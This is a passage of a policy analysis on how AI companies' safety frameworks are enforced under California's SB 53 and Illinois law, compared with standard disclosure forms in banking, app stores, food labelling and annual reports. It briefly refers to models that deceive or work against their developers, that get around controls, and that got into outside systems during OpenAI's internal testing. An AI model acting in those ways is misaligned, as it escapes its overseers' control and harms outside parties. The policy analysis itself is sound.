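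The disputed wording is in OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has a table of the risks and required safeguards for each level of danger. For High cybersecurity capability, the table requires protections "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These are meant to stop a model that deceives its developers or works against them. In the risk column, the passage about models that could get around OpenAI's controls begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy means that a model can carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

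The Midas Project read the safeguards column on its own and concluded that High cybersecurity capability was enough to require the protections. OpenAI read the two columns together and concluded that a model needed the protections only if it also had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the system card. The company said it was "confident in our compliance".

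Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, whose article gives The Midas Project's side, cites two other commentators who agreed with Calvin.

Both sides have some support in the text. The safeguards column states other conditions explicitly, such as requiring protections against misuse "for external deployment", but doesn't mention autonomy, which favours The Midas Project. In OpenAI's favour, the column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and the only risk in that row that misalignment protections would address is the one involving autonomy.

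A second table in the framework also supports reading across the columns. Its row on long-range autonomy requires a misalignment report if a model has High capabilities in any tracked category. Without the condition in the left-hand column, this requirement would apply to every High model, including those with no autonomy. But if this table already covers models with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the line in the cybersecurity row adds little on OpenAI's reading. OpenAI's reading is not absurd, but the Midas Project's fits the text somewhat better.

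The evidence about autonomy is weaker than the argument about wording. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement when it said that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy, and it accepted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy.

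If the model is above SB 53's computing threshold, the law protects OpenAI's statements about its compliance as long as they were reasonable and made in good faith, which is easier to show when a clause is ambiguous. The law has no such exception for failing to follow the framework itself, so a court that preferred The Midas Project's reading could still find a violation. The penalty might be low because the amount depends on severity.

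No public outcome appears to have followed. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Outsiders also have difficulty getting the most important facts, because the safeguards concern OpenAI's internal use of the model, and SB 53 keeps the summaries of risks from internal use confidential.

The same clause came up again that summer, after OpenAI's models got into outside systems during internal testing. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for internal deployment. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a new version of the framework.

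A different clause became relevant when OpenAI's Astra model reached the "Critical" level for hacking. The April 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused "some internal work" on Astra. Pausing some work may not count as a halt, but the duty ends once the company has specified the safeguards, so an auditor would need to know when OpenAI specified them to judge whether it complied.

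Illinois may settle some disputes of this kind earlier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. According to Akerman, a law firm, California and New York have no clear mechanism for checking whether a company follows its framework. An Illinois auditor will see unredacted documents and have to report any material deviation, and the company will have to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. But the auditor will check compliance with the company's own framework, so the audit will be easy to pass if the framework promises little.

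### Do penalties encourage vague promises?

A company can break a precise promise much more easily than a vague one, and the state laws don't penalise vagueness as such. For example, Gallagher says xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Anyone could see the conflict by comparing the two numbers, and under SB 53 that comparison could now be evidence in court.

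Pao and colleagues, who are lawyers, tell companies that courts often treat general statements about safety or responsible governance as "puffery", meaning promotional talk too vague to sue over. They also advise companies to document the factual basis for each claim before making it, which should make disclosures more accurate, though not necessarily more specific. A reader's comment under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk altogether. The law limits that option by requiring companies to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, but it doesn't require executives to discuss the subject in interviews.

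The fines are probably too small to explain much. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the law fully covers, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than California's maximum fine for one violation. Investor lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation could cost far more.

The best evidence that legal risk affects wording comes from Anthropic. Before SB 53, its Responsible Scaling Policy promised to put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a dangerous level of capability. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, but the state can enforce only the framework.

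The separation isn't complete, because SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If Anthropic's voluntary policy described a safeguard the company didn't use, the Attorney General could still act. But a company that sincerely made a voluntary promise and later dropped it would probably not be liable.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 of the voluntary policy. Legal risk doesn't explain the change well, because the promise was already outside the legally binding document. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's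 chief scientist, cited competition.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* called Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed but asked the company to restore its commitments and replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones.

Companies also loosened their frameworks before these laws existed. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53.

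| Clause | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI may release a model | Only if it rates the risk "medium" or below after safeguards | At the High level, once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| When it must stop development | If it rates the risk "critical" after safeguards | At the Critical level, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
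| Autonomy | A tracked category with its own risk levels | Self-improvement is still tracked; long-range autonomy is a "research category" without a High or Critical threshold |
| Persuasion | A tracked category | Not tracked |

The release rule became vaguer because "sufficiently" has no fixed scale, though an outsider would have struggled to check OpenAI's earlier ratings too. The rule on stopping development became stricter in one respect, since it now applies to what a model can do before safeguards reduce the risk. The change to autonomy had the clearest consequence, because in 2026 OpenAI's defence of the GPT-5.3-Codex release depended on an ability for which its framework no longer set a level. SB 53 can't have caused that change, so vaguer wording since the law passed is not by itself evidence that the law caused it.

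### Reports before and after SB 53

OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent (July 2025) and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) are a useful comparison because OpenAI treated each model as High capability in a new area, first biology and then cybersecurity. Much of the later card's detail about hacking tests comes from work that began before the law. OpenAI introduced its simulated network attacks in April 2025 and reworked its set of hacking challenges that July.

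The later card explains how OpenAI decides whether a model is High for hacking. A model has to pass three tests, though passing all three doesn't prove that it has reached that level. The card also says that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short on consistency. These details are helpful, but OpenAI needed to explain its first High rating for hacking whether or not SB 53 required it.

The explanation also leaves a question open. On the test that the card links to consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent and its predecessor 87. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

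√(0.90 × 0.10 / 102 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 102) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 points

A three-point gap could easily be due to chance. The simulated network attacks may have provided stronger evidence of consistency, but SB 53 doesn't require a company to report margins of error or show which result determined its conclusion.

xAI's main improvement in timing came before SB 53 applied. The company published its Grok 4 card late but its Grok 4.1 card on time, seven weeks after the governor signed the law. It may have been preparing for the law or responding to criticism. Its reports haven't become steadily more specific since then. For example, the Grok 4.6 card no longer included the human virology score.

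Google's safety-framework report for Gemini 3 Pro also came out before the law applied. In these cases, the public reports contain little new detail that can be traced to SB 53. The law's clearest additions are the compliance frameworks and the duty to justify material changes to them. The summaries of risks from internal use may contain much more, but they go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information on serious incidents, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

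## What standard forms did in finance, food, privacy and public purchasing

AI companies have had to fill in the European training-data form only since August 2025. That is too short a time to tell whether a form makes answers more specific or whether companies learn to complete it without revealing much. Banks, food makers, app developers and listed companies in the United States have answered standard questions for longer, and researchers have compared thousands of their answers.

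### The privacy notice for banks

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required US banks to send customers a yearly notice of how they collect and share personal information. At first there was no standard form. Hochhauser (2001), in *Lost in the Fine Print*, analysed 60 early notices and found they required third- or fourth-year college reading skills. Sheng and Cranor (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Effect of US Financial Privacy Legislation*, found that notices had become more complete under the law, but the choices banks gave customers had not changed significantly.

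In 2009, eight federal agencies issued a two-page privacy notice form for banks, after research that included a consumer test by Levy and Hastak (2008). The main part of the form is a table listing up to seven reasons for sharing data, such as joint marketing with other financial companies. For each reason, the bank states whether it shares data and whether the customer can limit the sharing. Banks can write their own notice, but the form is a safe way to meet the legal duty, and thousands of banks adopted it.

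Cranor, Idouchi and colleagues (2013), in *Are They Actually Any Different?*, wrote a program that found and read the forms of 3,422 institutions. The answers differed a great deal. For example, 1,898 institutions shared data for their own marketing and gave customers no way to refuse, while 1,373 didn't share it for that purpose. A customer who cared about this could have chosen a bank accordingly, but only by collecting the forms one at a time.

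The table also exposed apparent lawbreaking. Twenty-four institutions said they shared data for a purpose that customers have a legal right to refuse, but also said customers couldn't refuse. Cranor and colleagues asked why the regulators hadn't already noticed. Another 15 banks contradicted themselves by answering "Yes" to whether they shared data and "We don't share" to whether customers could limit it.

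Other parts of the same form produced almost no information. Each bank had to list Social Security numbers and exactly five more kinds of data it collected, chosen from a menu of 23. The six that banks listed most often were all among the first seven terms in the official instructions. Banks also had to name exactly five occasions on which they collected data, from a menu of 34, and the five most common answers were the first five on the menu. Since every bank had to stop at five, a missing item didn't mean the bank didn't collect it.

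The study covers only institutions whose copy of the form could be found through Google, and it assumes that the banks' disclosures are accurate. In a random sample of 50 banks, only 19 had a separate online privacy policy, so for many banks the short form had replaced a fuller document.

### Were the banks' notices less vague?

*Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues, 2016) scored 20 privacy policies using a ranking of vague terms that Bhatia and others had developed. A higher score means a vaguer policy.

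| Group | Policies | Rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks | 5 | Standard form | 0.52 |
| Companies in the US-EU Safe Harbor agreement | 5 | Required subjects, no set wording | 1.20 |
| Shops, telecoms companies and a job site | 10 | No specific rule on notices | 1.47 |

The paper gives an average of 1.36 for the last group, but the ten scores average 1.47. The row of averages seems to be shifted by one column.

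All five banks scored lower than all ten companies without a rule. If scores were unrelated to group, that would happen about once in 3,003 random arrangements, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the banks differ from shops and telecoms companies in more than their form. Regulators also wrote most of the form's text, so the low scores partly measure how plainly the regulators write.

Like California's training-data law, the Safe Harbor agreement listed subjects to cover and left the wording to companies. Its members' scores ran from 0.79 to 2.07, and they did only slightly better than the companies with no rule. With five companies, that difference could easily be luck.

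The form's table has no row for how long banks keep data, and the banks did badly on this subject. Two didn't mention it, and two scored 2.87, which is vaguer than any of the ten companies without a rule.

### How the form aged

The form covers information that a bank gets by providing financial services. When the agencies designed it, that was most of what a bank knew about its customers. Banks now also run apps and websites that track visitors, and much of that tracking falls outside the 1999 law.

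Xian, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, examined the websites of 2,073 of the largest US banks and found 915 that had the standard notice and at least one other privacy policy. Of these, 505 (55.2 per cent) answered "no" on the form to some kind of sharing for marketing but disclosed related sharing elsewhere.

Most of these banks were probably not lying. A bank can truthfully state on the form that it doesn't share customers' financial information with outside companies for their marketing, while letting advertisers track people who visit its website. Many of the conflicts involved cookies that only measure how people use a site, which some customers wouldn't think of as sharing. But a customer who read only the form would get the wrong impression, and the other policies often wouldn't correct it. Xian and colleagues found marketing cookies from other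 companies on 1,252 banks' websites, and only 184 of those banks disclosed them.

Banks were vaguer in their own privacy policies than on the standard form. In those policies, 115 banks promised not to share data "except as permitted by law" or something similar, which any bank that obeys the law could promise. On the standard form, 96 of the 115 reported that they shared data for marketing.

Compliance was still better under the law with a standard form. Almost every bank that the 1999 law required to let customers refuse sharing now did so, and the violations that Cranor and colleagues had found were rarer. About half of the 45 banks that admitted selling or sharing data as defined by California's privacy law, which has no standard form, didn't provide the opt-out it required. The two laws have different definitions and regulators, so the form may not be the reason for the difference.

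### App privacy labels

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label for each app by ticking the kinds of data the app collects and why. Google added a similar section to its app store in 2022. The labels use fixed categories, and anyone can read them before installing an app. Developers fill in the labels themselves on both stores, and at first each label on Apple's store carried a notice that Apple had not verified it.

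In January 2021, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* checked about two dozen iPhone apps and found more than a dozen privacy labels that were misleading or wrong. One game labelled as collecting no data was sending information to Facebook and Google.

Kollnig and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, tested 1,759 iPhone apps. Of those whose privacy labels stated that they collected no data, about four-fifths contained tracking software and about two-thirds contacted a known tracking company when first opened. Some of these labels may have been correct under Apple's rules, which don't count data as collected if it isn't kept after a request is answered. In 2023, the Mozilla Foundation compared the Google labels of 40 popular apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80 per cent.

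Dishonesty explains only some of the errors in privacy labels. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University watched 12 developers fill in Apple's labels and saw them report too much as well as too little, because they misunderstood the definitions or didn't know what data other companies' code in their apps collected. A label can therefore be specific and easy to compare but still false, even if nobody meant to mislead.

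### Sesame

Food labels are the usual model for AI disclosure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* notes that policymakers want "nutrition facts" for AI, and argues that food labels themselves have enforcement problems.

A US law that took effect on 1 January 2023 made sesame the ninth major allergen that food makers have to declare. Before that, they could list it under words such as "spices" without naming it. They now have to give a simple answer, and a company that gets it wrong may have to recall the product.

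Bakeries had difficulty because seeds from one product easily get into the next. A baker who wanted to leave sesame off the label had to keep it out of the bread, which could mean separate equipment and thorough cleaning. A warning such as "may contain sesame" didn't remove the duty to prevent contamination. Some companies found it cheaper to add a little sesame flour to the recipe and declare it. The Associated Press reported in December 2022 that bread at restaurant chains including Olive Garden, Wendy's and Chick-fil-A now contained sesame. People with the allergy could no longer eat foods they had eaten safely for years.

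The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disliked the practice but accepted that it was legal. In 2024, it warned Bimbo Bakeries, one of the country's largest bakers, for the opposite practice of listing sesame and nuts that weren't in the recipe. The news reports are examples, not a survey, so they don't show how common either practice was or how many people benefited when labels began to list sesame that had always been in the food.

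### Annual reports

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to publish an annual report called a 10-K. Regulators specify much of what it must cover, but companies write most of the text themselves.

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, studied 75,991 reports by 10,452 companies from 1996 to 2013. Median length doubled, from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Boilerplate and text repeated from the previous year both roughly tripled. The reports also became less specific, measured by how often they mentioned particular people, places, organisations, times or numbers.

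Dyer and colleagues used software to sort the text into 150 subjects and found that three accounted for nearly all of the extra length: the fair value of assets, internal financial controls, and risks to the business. New rules had expanded each subject, and the text on each grew sharply in the year its rule took effect. The growth did not disappear when they allowed for companies' size, complexity, debts and losses.

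Companies for which a rule was less relevant often wrote especially generic text, because a company with no unusual risks still had to write a section on risk. The effect was weaker for fair value, where companies seem to have felt freer to write less if the subject hardly mattered to them.

Two of these measures are less damning than they sound. The study counts a four-word phrase as boilerplate if it is extremely common in that year's reports, so wording that regulators prescribe will count even if readers find it useful. Specificity is the number of specific terms per 1,000 words, so it can fall while the total number of specific terms rises. The trend implies a drop of about 12 over the period. If the rate fell from 57 to 45, a 23,000-word report at the start would have had about 1,300 specific terms and a 50,000-word report at the end about 2,250. Investors got more facts but had to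 find them in a much longer document.

Dyer and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that the reports became worse. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of “the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, likewise advises against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding.

### The AI FactSheet

The case most similar to AI developers' own disclosures comes from US cities and counties that buy AI products, such as chatbots for residents or software that checks building permits. In 2023 they formed the GovAI Coalition, which wrote an AI FactSheet for companies that want to sell to them. Its 23 open-ended questions cover training data, test results, known weaknesses and other subjects, and companies type their answers into blank text boxes.

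For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed the 39 FactSheets the coalition had received by October 2025 and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them. Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (a substantive answer).

Companies did best at describing what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 got full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest score and 7 the highest. One company wrote that its data was "collected with proprietary methods" and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". On testing, 21 FactSheets contained no performance results (the paper gives 22 in another place), and 18 of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no figure.

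The figures that did appear weren't always useful. One company reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but didn't describe the test questions. No company reported a result on a public test, so a city couldn't compare two products. Some companies answered the question about performance with time saved, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A buyer would want to know that, but it doesn't show how often the reports were wrong.

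In interviews, companies said they treated the FactSheet partly as advertising, because the coalition posts completed forms in a searchable registry. They also worried that rivals would read the forms. Many had built their product on another company's model and didn't know what data had gone into that model. The coalition mainly checks whether the form is complete, so a vague answer passes.

City staff still found the form useful for starting conversations, since a weak answer showed them what to ask next. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using it that way and relying on audits or trials to judge quality. They did the study in partnership with the coalition and took part in its meetings, which gave them good access but may have made them kinder to the form. The 39 companies had chosen to submit a form, so companies that did not may be vaguer.

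### Which features carry over to AI developers

| Case | Kind of answer | Who checks it | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank form, sharing table | Yes or no | Regulators, and anyone with a program to read it | Answers that differ between banks |
| Bank form, data collected | Exactly five items from a menu | Nobody could learn much by checking | The first items on the menu |
| App labels | Ticks in fixed categories | Rarely anyone | Clear answers, many of them wrong |
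| Sesame | Declared or not | The FDA, backed by recalls | Clear labels, but some companies added sesame |
| Annual reports | Free text on required subjects | Regulators and investors who sue | Longer, more generic text |
| AI FactSheet | Free text under 23 questions | The coalition, for completeness | Specific on uses, vague on data and tests |

The two parts of the bank form are the most informative comparison, because the same banks filled in both at the same time and under the same law. Neither penalties nor the banks' attitudes can therefore explain why the yes-or-no table produced useful answers and the menus didn't. The other cases differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but fixed choices without checks produced false labels in the app stores, and the free text in annual reports became generic despite the threat of lawsuits.

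Fixed choices should suit AI developers where the company knows the answer, such as whether it trained on customers' conversations. They work badly if the list lets a company avoid a specific answer, as when OpenAI ticked "Other" on the European form's question about licences. Xian and colleagues suspect a similar problem at banks, which may describe sharing as "joint marketing" because that category doesn't require them to let customers refuse. A fixed list would also become outdated faster in AI than the bank form did, which took years, because a developer might start using a new kind of training data with its next model. Regulators would have to revise the categories often, but keep some core questions unchanged so that readers could compare years.

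A form that has a box for a test score is useful only if it also has boxes for details such as the model version and a human score. Leading AI developers can supply comparable figures more easily than the FactSheet companies, because they often run the same public tests as their rivals. They also can't credibly claim to lack information about a model they trained themselves, although a small company that adapts someone else's model can.

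There are only a dozen or so large developers, too few for the statistics that found patterns among 3,422 banks. But one person can read every form, and a regulator can question every weak answer, which bank regulators could hardly do. However, so few companies can easily watch one another, and if none of them fills in a difficult field, as happened with the European list of crawled websites, none stands out.

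Penalties for false answers could work for AI disclosures too, but the bakeries' experience is a warning. Proving that trillions of words contain no personal information would be far harder than cleaning an oven. If developers are penalized for a false "no" but never for a "yes", every developer will answer "yes", and some may stop trying to remove the information. Regulators could instead require each developer to check a random sample of its filtered data and report how much personal information remained. Companies that filtered carefully would then report less.
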